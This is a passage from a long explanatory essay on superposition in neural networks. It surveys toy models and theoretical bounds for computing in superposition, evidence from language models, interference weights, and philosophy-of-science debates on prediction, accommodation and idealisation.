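The robustness experiments concerned features that a network has already stored in a crowded layer, but superposition might also help a network compute new features. Gurnee and colleagues call the storage of features in superposition representational superposition, and their computation in superposition computational superposition. In the residual stream, the features already exist, and the model only has to compress them so that a later layer can recover them. In an MLP layer, the neurons must compute new features, such as "social security" from "social" and "security". Each neuron applies its nonlinear function to a mixture of features, which adds interference that Gurnee and colleagues did not fully understand.

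A layer computes in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions of its input than it has neurons. This is feasible only if few features are active at once.

### Absolute values in 40 neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the absolute value, which normally takes two ReLU neurons:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

The features now ranged from −1 to 1. The network had a ReLU on its hidden layer, and its input and output weights were independent:

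*h* = ReLU(*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*)

*y′* = ReLU(*W*<sub>2</sub>*h* + *b*)

With three features and six neurons, the network learned the expected way to compute absolute values, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side. The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values without sharing neurons. Importance fell by 20% from each feature to the next. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while many others had one primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its primary feature, a pattern researchers had already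 seen in language models.

Some neurons shared features unequally. Suppose that one neuron handles the positive side of *x*<sub>1</sub> and the negative side of *x*<sub>2</sub>. With equal weights, it computes ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and adds the result to both outputs. In the asymmetric version, the input weights are 2 and −1/2, and the output weights are 1/2 and 2:

| Input | Correct outputs | Equal weights | Asymmetric weights |
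|---|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0, *x*<sub>2</sub> = −1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.25, 1 |

Each feature's own output is still correct, because 2 × 1/2 = 1. The second feature now barely interferes with the first, but the first interferes with the second four times as much as before. A second neuron can cancel this larger interference by computing ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub>) and subtracting four times the result from the second output, which changes the 4 in the table to 0. Elhage and colleagues found that the inhibition was strong enough to turn positive interference into negative interference, which the output ReLU removes.

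Sharing causes an error when both features are active. For *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8, the shared neuron has the value 1.6 and adds 3.2 to the second output. The inhibiting neuron subtracts 4, and the neuron for the positive side of *x*<sub>2</sub> adds 0.8, so the total is 0 instead of 0.8. The two features in this example still take four neurons, as they would without sharing, so sharing saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron has other uses.

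Elhage and colleagues could not easily measure how much the network gained from superposition. Superposition appeared when they made the features sparser, but this also changed the task, so losses at different sparsities are not comparable. A fairer baseline would be a network that computes 20 of the 100 absolute values perfectly at the same sparsity and ignores the rest.

### Many ANDs from few neurons

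Later theoretical work studied logical ANDs instead of absolute values. The AND of two on-or-off features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1), but computing every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* how a layer can compute all the pairs with far fewer.

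Each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages the activations of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each reads any given feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons then read both "social" and "security". If only these two features are active, all 25 neurons have the value 1, so their average is 1. If "social" and "club" are active instead, only the neurons among the 25 that also read "club" are active, about 5% of them, so the average is about 0.05. With two unrelated features active, it falls to about 0.0025. The same 10,000 neurons are used for every pair, although some pairs will be computed less accurately than others because few neurons read both features.

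Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log *m*, where *m* is the number of features. Their proof uses the eighth power. If we ignore the unknown constant and the required precision, log<sup>8</sup> *m* is smaller than the number of feature pairs only above about 10,000 features. The theorem therefore describes very large layers, though looser error limits may let smaller layers use fewer neurons than pairs, as in the example.

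In a language model, the inputs to an MLP layer are probably in superposition too. The layer then also has to filter out interference from the input, which raises the required number of neurons to about √*m*, times powers of log *m*. (The abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper gives *m*<sup>2/3</sup>.) Errors can also grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues solve this by alternating computing layers with "error correction" layers, which shrink the interference by a constant factor.

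Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can recover all the ANDs from a wide enough layer with random weights. This is evidence that training can easily reach such representations, since it could begin from one. But it also means that an AND found with a linear probe may be a by-product of the weights that no later layer uses. They suggest this as an explanation for a 2024 report that linear probes can recover arbitrary XORs of concepts (one or the other, but not both) from language models.

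### How much a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider a network design that must be able to compute any chosen list of *m′* pairs, given the right weights. With *m* inputs there are about *m*²/2 pairs, so there are about (*m*²/2)<sup>*m′*</sup> possible lists. Different lists need different weights, and telling the lists apart takes about *m′* log *m′* bits, so the weights must contain at least that many. A layer with *n* neurons and *n* inputs has *n*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n* must be at least of order √(*m′* log *m′*). A more careful proof extends the bound to networks that are wrong on some inputs.

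Their own construction comes close to this limit. It assigns each output a random set of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to them. A bias of −1 keeps these neurons inactive unless both inputs are present. Features that contribute to many outputs would cause too much interference, so for these the construction assigns codes to the inputs instead, as Hänni and colleagues do.

| Result | What the network computes | Neurons per layer |
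|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairs of *m* features, each with its own input | A power of log *m* |
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairs, with inputs in superposition | √*m*, times powers of log *m* |
| Hänni and colleagues | A deep circuit with *m* gates per layer | *m*<sup>2/3</sup>, times powers of log *m* |
| Adler and Shavit | Any list of *m′* pairs, two inputs active | √*m′* log *m′* is enough |
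| Adler and Shavit | The same | At least √(*m′* log *m′*) |

A layer that computes every pair doesn't need to store a list of pairs, because the weights that read its output determine which pairs are used. Its larger number of outputs, about *m*²/2, therefore doesn't by itself show that the first two rows beat the last one.

The lower bound implies that a layer of *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* chosen outputs. For 4,096 neurons that is one or two million, ignoring constants. The number of features a layer can store can in principle grow exponentially with its width when the number of active features is fixed, so the limit on computing is much tighter. These results assume on-or-off features, and the size of Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

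The bounds describe what networks can compute with suitable weights, but trained networks may work differently. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a one-layer network with a limited number of neurons on the all-pairs task and described the circuits it learned as dense, unlike the small random subsets used in the theory. However, Adler and Shavit cite their later work, in which small networks learned the routing technique through ordinary training.

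### A toy model that was not computing in superposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a toy model in which training seemed to produce computation in superposition. The network had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features with 50 neurons, and it achieved a lower loss than a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest. The paper called this compressed computation, but already expressed doubt that it was the same as computation in superposition, because the solutions seemed to depend too little on sparsity.

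Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, an analysis first posted in June 2025, traced the advantage to another part of the network. The features entered a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions along random directions, which were not exactly at right angles. The stream carried the input straight to the output, so each output also received a little of every other feature. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the setup is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

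*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where the matrix *M* mixes the features. Without *M*, ignoring half the features gives a loss of 1/12, or 0.083, per feature, because a missed feature has an average squared error of 1/6. The trained network did not beat this figure on sparse inputs. When Bhagat's team took a network trained with the mixing term and continued training it without the term, its loss went straight back to this level. With random mixing matrices, more mixing gave a lower loss, up to a point. This is good evidence that the network was exploiting the mixing, although the team could not fully reconstruct how.

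Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing term and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. They changed the loss because squared error favours getting half the features right, whereas the fourth power favours spreading the error across all of them. For example, if a network computes one of two features perfectly and misses the other by 1, the total is 1 under either loss. If it misses both by 0.8, the total is 1.28 with squared error but only 0.82 with the fourth power.

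The network trained with the fourth-power loss computed all 100 features about equally well. A network that computed only half of them had 28 times the loss. Each feature activated a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the second feature's output was always the strongest. A network rebuilt from the codes and three numbers had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network.

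This looks much more like the sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues, and it is the better toy evidence. But the result depends on the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got shared codes with every loss exponent above 2 that they tried, while the usual squared error gave the solution that ignores half the features. The 2022 network did share neurons under squared error, perhaps because, unlike this one, it had a ReLU on its output to remove negative interference. Language models aren't trained on either loss, so the toy models don't show which solution their training would favour.

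### Factual recall in early layers

Recalling a fact about a person is a natural place to look for computation in superposition. The tokens of a name are ambiguous on their own, so a model has to combine "Michael" with "Jordan" to recall basketball, and it has to learn a great many such combinations.

In the 2023 series of posts *Fact Finding*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer this process in Pythia 2.8B. They studied how the model recalls which sport an athlete plays, and narrowed the lookup to a few early MLP layers acting on the last token of the name. After these layers, a linear probe could read the sport. They could not explain how the individual neurons did the lookup.

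The study is good evidence about where the model combines the name with the fact. Superposition would explain why the researchers found no neuron-level account, but they might also have been looking at the wrong units, or the lookup might have no simple description. The layers they studied had about 51,000 neurons, far more than the number of athletes, so these facts alone did not require shared neurons. The argument that neurons must be shared depends on everything else the model knows, which nobody has counted.

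Error correction is a different kind of evidence. If a layer removes interference, its output should stay nearly flat under small changes to its input. Hänni and colleagues cite 2023 work that found such plateaus around the activations of GPT-2 small, and call it weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim on large language models that point to error correction for specific features. A network could also need error correction for features that it only stores in superposition, so the plateaus don't show that it computes in superposition.

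### Interference weights

Superposition also complicates the connections between features in different layers. The direct connection from one latent to a later one is the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. Two unrelated latents can therefore have a nonzero connection just because the layer is crowded and their directions overlap. The simplest example is the 2022 network, whose task is to copy each feature. Each feature should have a connection of 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature, but five features arranged in a pentagon have connections of 0.31 and −0.81 to one another.

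In an informal Anthropic note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that interference weights are a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general. Attribution graphs, which trace why a model behaved as it did on one example, avoid most of the problem, which is the main reason the team developed them. For example, among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a given latent has about 1,400 chance overlaps of 0.05 or more in size, and a real connection of that strength would be hard to tell apart from them. But if only 100 latents are active on each input, then on about seven inputs in eight none of the latents with these chance overlaps will be active.

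In toy models, researchers know the right answer and can say which weights are interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a follow-up from the same group, studies the problem in a real but very small model, where a strange connection could also be part of a computation that nobody has understood. Removing the connection and measuring the loss would help, but the result could mislead. In the absolute-value network, for example, the inhibiting neuron's connection from the first feature to the second has no meaning in the task, yet removing it would make the network worse because it cancels another error.

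Storing features in too few dimensions produces interference weights. Finding these weights in a language model would be evidence of superposition between layers, but it would not show whether a layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

### Compared with storage

The evidence for computing in superposition is much weaker than the evidence for storing features in it. For storage, researchers can count tokens, and a model's vocabulary is usually several times its width. Nobody has a comparable count of the functions that an MLP layer computes. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) concludes that a count of dimensions cannot by itself identify computation in superposition. It proves that 2*k* dimensions can carry every pairwise AND of inputs with *k* active features if a layer does not have to represent features as directions.

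The compound words in Pythia's early layers are still the best candidate for computing with more features than neurons in a language model. Detecting a compound word requires an AND of two tokens, and the shared neurons that do it work much as in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. But the study covered far fewer phrases than there were neurons in any of the layers. A stronger test would use more phrases than neurons, say 10,000 common phrases in one layer of the smallest Pythia model, and count how many can each be detected by a few neurons. It would need a layer with random weights as a control, since such a layer can contain ANDs without having learned any. It would also need to show that removing a phrase's neurons worsens the model's predictions after that phrase.

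## Which results were predicted and which were explained afterwards

Finding that a layer detects more phrases than it has neurons would be more convincing if researchers had predicted it. Much of the existing evidence about superposition is harder to assess because researchers knew some of it before they built the toy models, found some of it later, and changed the theory in response to some of it.

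### Prediction and accommodation

A theory accommodates a result if someone built or adjusted the theory to fit that result. In the usual modern sense, a theory predicts a result if nobody used the result to build the theory. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether prediction deserves more credit than accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that William Whewell held in the nineteenth century that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

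A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows the appeal of Whewell's view. A forecaster calls 99 coin tosses correctly before they happen, then calls the hundredth. A bystander watches the same 99 tosses, recites the results, and makes the same call for the hundredth. Most people would trust the forecaster's call more, because the forecaster seems to have a method that works.

Timing alone is a poor criterion, however. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it, but Elie Zahar argued that it could still count as a new success for general relativity because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory. John Worrall developed this idea by separating a theory's core from the quantities it leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that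 the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands support that value only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. If the same value correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that result supports the wave theory itself.

Deborah Mayo calls a test of a hypothesis severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. Evidence used to build a hypothesis can also test it severely. For example, a teacher who calculates a class's average exam score gets the average straight from the data, but a wrong average would not have fitted the scores. In contrast, if a researcher compares many childhood experiences with many later traits and reports the strongest correlations, some are likely to be due to chance, so they have not passed a severe test.

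In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue that accommodation is risky because real data contain errors, and a theory adjusted to fit the data too closely will fit the errors too. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when researchers fail to guard against this. The debate is still open, and Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodation has an advantage over prediction.

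Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes. Each has a hard core of claims that its supporters keep, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when results conflict with the programme. Lakatos thought such changes acceptable if each new version predicted something unexpected, and he counted a programme as successful to the extent that those predictions came true. In his view, a programme that only explained anomalies after they were found made no progress, however well it fit the facts.

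### The claims and their dates

The table lists ten claims about superposition. The evidence comes from language models except where it mentions image classifiers.

| Claim | Stated | Evidence | Did the evidence shape the claim? | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers represent more features than they have dimensions | Before 2022 | Polysemantic neurons, known earlier; shared neurons for compound words, 2023; token vectors, 2025 | The polysemantic neurons did | A separate neuron for each compound word |
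| Rarer features share dimensions more | 2022 | Later layers of an image classifier, known earlier; no direct test since | Possibly | Rare features that overlap no more than common ones of equal importance |
| Features switch abruptly between arrangements | 2022 | Both sudden and gradual growth during training, 2025 | No | Individual features that move smoothly from one arrangement to another |
| The toy model's polytopes may not carry over | 2022 | No polytopes of this kind reported by 2026, but no thorough search | No | Pentagons or opposite pairs throughout a language model |
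| Correlated features lie side by side when space is short | 2022 | Clusters of related latents, 2023 | No | Related features no closer than unrelated ones in a crowded layer |
| Correlations in text arrange the months in a circle | 2026 | Circles of days and months, 2024 | Yes | Circles whose order does not follow patterns in the text |
| Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models have less superposition | 2022 | Neurons that track concepts better, 2026 | No | As much sharing as in dense models that do the same amount of computation |
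| Adversarial training reduces superposition | 2022 | Image classifiers, 2025, with mixed results | No | More features per dimension after such training |
| Layers compute more functions than they have neurons | 2022 | Compound words, 2023; no count of functions | No | Nothing observable without a list of the functions |
| Part of the loss falls as one over the width | 2025 | Four model families, 2025; the Chinchilla scaling law, 2022 | The derivation did not need it | A much slower fall |

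### What researchers already knew in 2022

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the best way to validate their toy models was to check whether the models' predictions were consistent with what researchers had observed about polysemantic neurons. They then listed the four observations described earlier, all of which were already known. The existence of polysemantic neurons had suggested the superposition hypothesis in the first place, so it should not also count as a successful prediction.

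The observation that clean and polysemantic neurons occur in the same layer more plausibly counts as new support. Nobody designed the toy networks to produce both kinds, and the mixture appeared when the team trained a network to compute absolute values. As with Mercury's orbit and general relativity, the fact was already known but may not have shaped the model.

But the match also depended on the choice of sparsity, because the mixture appeared only at intermediate sparsity. The theory leaves this quantity open, and observation helps to set it. For example, two equally important features should share a dimension only below a certain density. A researcher who doesn't know their density could conclude that they are rare if they share a dimension and common if they don't. Neither finding tests the theory until someone measures the density separately.

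The claims about depth have the same weakness. Elhage and colleagues attributed polysemantic neurons to rarer features in the later layers of an image classifier and in the first layer of language models. The theory can therefore fit either a clean or a highly polysemantic early layer, by assuming a different feature density for each.

Explaining a known fact afterwards also carries the risk that the fact is wrong. Elhage and colleagues remarked that superposition might explain why mixture-of-experts (MoE) models had not proved more effective, despite a seemingly compelling case for them. Developers have since used MoE in many of their strongest models, so the theory may have explained something that was only temporarily true.

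### Forecasts made ahead of their tests

In 2022, before anyone had looked for polytopes in a language model, Elhage and colleagues wrote that these shapes might be partly peculiar to the toy model. Researchers have since reported clusters and circles instead. This forecast deserves only modest credit, because its wording, "much more uncertain", is compatible with either outcome and nobody has searched thoroughly for polytopes. But it does mean that a supporter who now says superposition never required polytopes in language models is repeating a position from 2022 rather than retreating from a failed prediction.

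The MoE forecast was more definite because it specified a kind of model, a reason and the direction of the expected difference. Most later comparisons found that neurons in MoE models track concepts better, as the forecast implied. But some of these comparisons were not severe tests. There were more candidate neurons in the MoE models, so those models might have scored better even if the forecast were wrong.

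Elhage and colleagues also suggested that superposition could explain why adversarial attacks transfer between networks and why robust models might be easier to interpret. They cited existing research on both points, so these were at least partly explanations of known results. Their claim that adversarial training would reduce superposition was more of a prediction, although they had already seen this happen in their own toy networks.

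Tests of that forecast on larger image classifiers gave mixed results. Bereska and colleagues linked a fall in the number of features after adversarial training to harder tasks and narrower networks, but they drew this rule from the same results it explains. Applying it to a new case, such as a language model, would make it a prediction. Language models have a hard task because they must choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so if difficulty causes the fall, adversarial training should reduce the number of features in them.

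In Maher's coin example, the forecaster's success is impressive because it covers 99 tosses. A forecast of only "more" or "less" is like a single toss, and someone guessing two such forecasts at random would get at least one right three times out of four. The MoE and adversarial forecasts are more than guesses because there were reasons behind them, but their record is too short to show that the theory makes reliable predictions about large networks.

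The prediction about loss is more specific because it includes an exponent of 1, which the MIT team derived from the way random directions overlap, without using the measured losses of any language model. In Worrall's terms, the team did not need the measurements to construct the theory, although it published both together and DeepMind's scaling law had been public since 2022. The test was also fairly severe, because the loss would have fallen much more slowly with width under weak superposition.

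The fit in this test had many adjustable constants, so it may be overfitted. A separate fit to the Chinchilla models gave a similar exponent, which makes overfitting somewhat less likely.

### Clusters and circles

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks place correlated features side by side when there is not enough room to put them at right angles. They also wrote that correlations seemed essential for understanding superposition in the real world. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that related latents form clusters in language models. This result was therefore partly predicted.

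The prediction was flexible, though, because if related features had been at right angles, a supporter could have said that the layer had enough room for them. Correlation also doesn't explain some clusters, such as the latents for different scientists, so the theory needs a further assumption to account for them.

The 2022 paper did not predict circles for days or months. Its closest result was a hexagon made of three pairs of correlated features, which the team said six independent features would not form. The team also raised the question of curved feature sets in an appendix on features that occupy several dimensions, but did not predict which ones would appear. Engels and colleagues reported the circles in 2024. Two years later, Prieto and colleagues presented their work as an explanation of structures that researchers had observed but that the standard picture did not explain.

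They also explain in a footnote why the 2022 experiments with correlated pairs did not show the effect. In those experiments, every main axis of the data carried substantial variance, so a layer too narrow to represent all the axes merged the two features in a pair into one. In ordinary text, a few patterns account for much of the variance, so a narrow layer can represent those patterns and still keep the words distinct.

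Zahar called a change to a theory ad hoc if it has no new consequences, if no one has confirmed any of them, or if it does not fit the spirit of the research programme. The appeal to correlations does not seem ad hoc in any of these senses. It fits the programme, since Elhage and colleagues had already studied correlations. It also implies that circles should give way to other arrangements in wider layers and that weight decay should strengthen clusters, and both happened in Prieto's experiments. However, those experiments used small networks, and the paper reported the results together with the explanation.

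### Critics: the definition of a feature bends to fit

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the superposition hypothesis could be "comfortably dismissed" if neural networks could not noisily represent more features than they have neurons. Their toy model did represent more features than neurons, but this showed only that superposition is possible. They gave no comparable condition for rejecting the hypothesis in language models. They also said they were not overly attached to any of their three definitions of a feature and thought it important not to settle on one too early.

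In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind interpretability researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued that this vagueness hides an important difference between two hypotheses. Smith accepted the weak linear representation hypothesis, that some features are directions. Under the strong feature hypothesis, a model's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and each direction has a meaning people can understand. If this is true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Smith thought that few people stated this view outright but that many research plans depended on it.

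One objection is that a model may know something without having a feature for it. For example, a chess-playing network might always move its knights legally without any feature that represents the rule, because several circuits together produce the correct moves. Another objection is that a direction might play a role inside a computation, like the counter in a program's loop, without matching anything in the input or output. Such a direction would be hard to interpret from the texts that activate it.

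In the discussion below the post, Smith said that a mechanism that is difficult to describe in terms of directions would be evidence against the strong hypothesis, and thought the circles reported by Engels and colleagues showed that not all features are one-dimensional. But a supporter could avoid refutation by adopting a vaguer definition of "feature" that includes the circles, which Smith called "a common move". A commenter doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot interpret. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. The concern about refutation extends beyond this post, and Barez and colleagues, who include superposition among the field's core hypotheses, cite recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and could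 refute.

The criticism is correct for the general claim that language models represent more features than they have dimensions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, a layer that represents only formality and friendliness has unlimited features, because every mixture of the two counts as one and has its own direction. Almost any layer then has superposition, so the claim is uninformative. Elhage and colleagues preferred a definition that excludes arbitrary mixtures, but to refute the claim under that definition, a researcher would need to know which properties a much larger network would devote neurons to.

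The criticism is weaker when researchers choose the features before looking at the model. Gurnee and colleagues could have found a separate neuron for each compound word, but found shared neurons. Choosing tokens as features also fixes the number of features in advance, although the outcome of the token test was almost inevitable. A supporter cannot redefine the features afterwards without giving up the original test. However, the result applies only to the features chosen.

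The strong hypothesis is also easier to refute than its critics sometimes suggest. Smith pointed out that it seems to imply a definite set of true features, which a sufficiently large and well-tuned sparse autoencoder should find. In 2025, after Smith had made this point, Paulo and Belrose reported that different training runs disagreed, which makes a single complete set of features less plausible.

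### Defenders: ordinary revision and a working tool

Supporters can reply that every theory needs extra assumptions to produce a prediction, and that scientists often revise those assumptions first when a prediction fails. One such assumption in the toy model is that features are identical and independent. Elhage and colleagues called superposition in real networks "almost certainly non-uniform" in 2022, so their main claim does not depend on that simplification. In Lakatos's terms, the hard core would be the claim that networks store more features than dimensions and use nonlinear functions to limit interference, while the polytopes and the independence of features would belong to the protective belt.

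This defence is reasonable, but it needs a limit. Replacing one-dimensional features with multidimensional ones changes what the theory counts, as the weekday example showed. If supporters could switch between these descriptions whenever a result was inconvenient, the core of the theory would rule out very little. A strict rule, such as the one Engels and colleagues used to define multidimensional features, lets researchers decide what counts as a feature before they ask whether a layer has too many features for its dimensions.

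The other defence, which Greenspan and colleagues make, is that the theory led to a useful method, sparse autoencoders. Despite the criticism, Smith called this "genuinely quite great science", because the toy model gave theoretical reasons to expect the method to find interesting representations, and it did.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed using sparse coding to find feature directions in a trained model. Sparse coding describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They expected the list to be perhaps a thousand or more times longer than the number of neurons, and warned that nobody would know how many features to look for. The following year, Bricken's team trained sparse autoencoders and found latents that were easier to interpret than neurons, so the forecast about the method was successful.

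The forecast's success is much weaker support for the theory behind the method. Since sparse autoencoders also produce interpretable latents from models with random weights, the forecast might have succeeded even if language models did not learn to use superposition. A method can also be useful when its theory is wrong. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted where the planets would appear even though it placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. Smith later came to see sparse autoencoders as valuable for exploration and approximation rather than for finding a model's true variables.

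Lakatos judged revisions to a theory by whether they lead to new facts, and by that standard the record is uneven. The 1/width result is the best case, since it connects the geometry of features to a measurement unrelated to interpretability. The work on correlated features has predicted new effects mainly in small networks, but it can be tested in larger ones. For example, Prieto's and Karkada's accounts differ on whether circles should weaken as layers widen. The evidence so far, from 2025, predates both accounts and compares models that differ in more than width. A cleaner test would train models that differ only in width. No one has done this yet, so both accounts' predictions were made before the result is known.

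## What carries over from small synthetic networks to large models

Prieto's account of circles starts from a small autoencoder for lists of words and Karkada's from a set of word embeddings, and both make claims about language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes toy models as extremely simplified and strongly distorted versions of their targets, which often include only a few causes and usually predict poorly. They can still show that something is possible, as the 2022 network did for superposition. Using one to support claims about a large model requires a further reason to expect the large model to behave like the small one, and philosophers disagree about what kind of justification is needed.

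### Idealisations that researchers can remove

An idealisation is a deliberate distortion that makes a system easier to study, such as treating the ice on a rink as frictionless. In Galilean idealisation, scientists can often put the missing detail back later. If a little friction changes a skater's path only a little, a calculation without friction is a useful guide to a real rink. Ronald Laymon turned this into the condition that a system's behaviour must get closer to the ideal behaviour as the system gets closer to the ideal.

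In a 2022 experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a pentagon of features stretched when one feature became slightly rarer and collapsed when it became much rarer. A regular shape is therefore a fair guide to feature geometry only while the features are nearly alike.

Prieto and colleagues dropped a different simplifying assumption, that features are independent, by replacing artificial features with words from Wikipedia. They reproduced their main results on a second collection of web text. Thousands of words still shared 800 dimensions, but related words now lay close together. The independence assumption therefore affected how the features were arranged much more than how crowded they were.

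Researchers are unlikely to add back every detail that separates the 2022 network from a language model. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue from examples in physics that requiring this is too strict, and that looser comparisons with more realistic models can also justify using an idealised one. By their looser standard, the Wikipedia experiment supports the toy model's central claim, although it kept the single layer and the task of reconstructing the input.

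### Details that make no difference

Some distortions may never need correcting, because the details they leave out don't affect the behaviour in question. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) use the term "minimal models" for models that rely on this. Their main example, as *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* describes it, is a computer model in which particles move around a hexagonal grid. The model looks nothing like water, but averages over many particles reproduce the way a fluid flows through a pipe.

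Physicists can show why this works using renormalisation, which repeatedly replaces small blocks of a system with their averages. This discards details that don't matter and keeps general properties that do, such as the fact that particles affect only their neighbours. Many different systems end up with the same large-scale description, and such systems form a universality class. Batterman and Rice hold that the model explains the fluid because of this demonstration, not because the two have features in common. Marc Lange objected that an explanation of a fluid's behaviour can be complete without this demonstration. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that, without it, nobody could tell whether the match was a coincidence or how far to trust the model. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* argues more generally that scientists may use an idealised model to explain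 a system if both belong to the same universality class.

Nobody has shown this for the 2022 network and a language model. Greenspan and colleagues propose adapting renormalisation to neural networks, but they don't claim that networks meet physicists' strict conditions. They also leave open how much we can learn about a network's behaviour from universality classes.

The prediction about loss and width comes closest to having an argument for why it should carry over to large models. It depends on the mean squared overlap between vectors. When vectors greatly outnumber dimensions, this overlap is nearly the same for random vectors as for perfectly arranged ones, so the exact arrangement hardly matters. The argument fails for vectors that crowd into a few directions, as the token vectors of many small language models seem to do.

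### Results that survive changes to the model

In the 1960s the biologist Richard Levins suggested studying one problem with several models that make different simplifications. If the models give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification, or as Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Critics replied that agreement between models is no substitute for evidence about the world. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) defends the method, arguing that such results have some confirmation even without direct empirical evidence.

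Superposition in toy networks is robust in this sense. It appears over a wide range of sizes and densities, with a quadratic function in place of the ReLU, and with inputs that record which words occur together in real text. But robustness analysis requires the models to be independent, and nearly all of these networks compress a list of features and then rebuild it. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, relay William Wimsatt's warning about "illusory robustness", which arises when researchers wrongly assume independence. They add that agreement across a set of models is little evidence about the world unless there is reason to think at least one of them is correct, and no language model has the task of rebuilding a list of features.

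A result that disappears can be more informative than one that carries over, because we learn an assumption that it depended on. Clusters replaced the polytopes when the features became correlated. The shared codes for computing 100 ReLU functions disappeared when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim switched back to squared error.

### The assumptions of the 2022 network

The next table lists the toy model's main assumptions, a prediction that depends on each, and whether the assumption holds in language models.

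| Assumption | Prediction that depends on it | Does it hold in language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Features are rare | Superposition itself | Yes for tokens, and probably for most names and phrases |
| Features are independent | Regular polytopes, with no preferred order of features | No |
| Features are equally rare | Equal shares of a dimension, such as 2/5 in a pentagon | No; token frequency falls roughly as 1/rank |
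| Features are never negative | Opposite pairs | It depends on how one describes the features |
| Researchers know every feature | Measurements of feature dimensionality | Only for lists fixed in advance, such as tokens |
| The network has to rebuild its input | All harmful overlap counts equally, whatever the features mean | Partly; layers must preserve information, but the loss depends only on the next token |
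| One layer, which writes and reads each feature along the same direction | Angles between feature directions determine interference | No; reading and writing directions can differ, and later layers may remove interference |

Opposite pairs work because the features can't be negative. If the first feature could be −0.5, it would put the hidden layer in the same state as the second feature at 0.5. But a quantity with two ends, such as the formality of a text, can be described as two features, "formal" and "informal", that never occur together and would naturally point in opposite directions. An opposite pair in a language model would therefore be evidence of superposition only if the two features were unrelated.

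Elhage and colleagues ran into a limit of the reconstruction task when they put a ReLU on the middle layer to imitate an MLP layer. Copying the input doesn't need a nonlinear function, and when they also gave that layer a bias, training made the bias positive for every neuron, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. They switched to absolute values because a network can't compute them without the ReLU.

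### Induction heads

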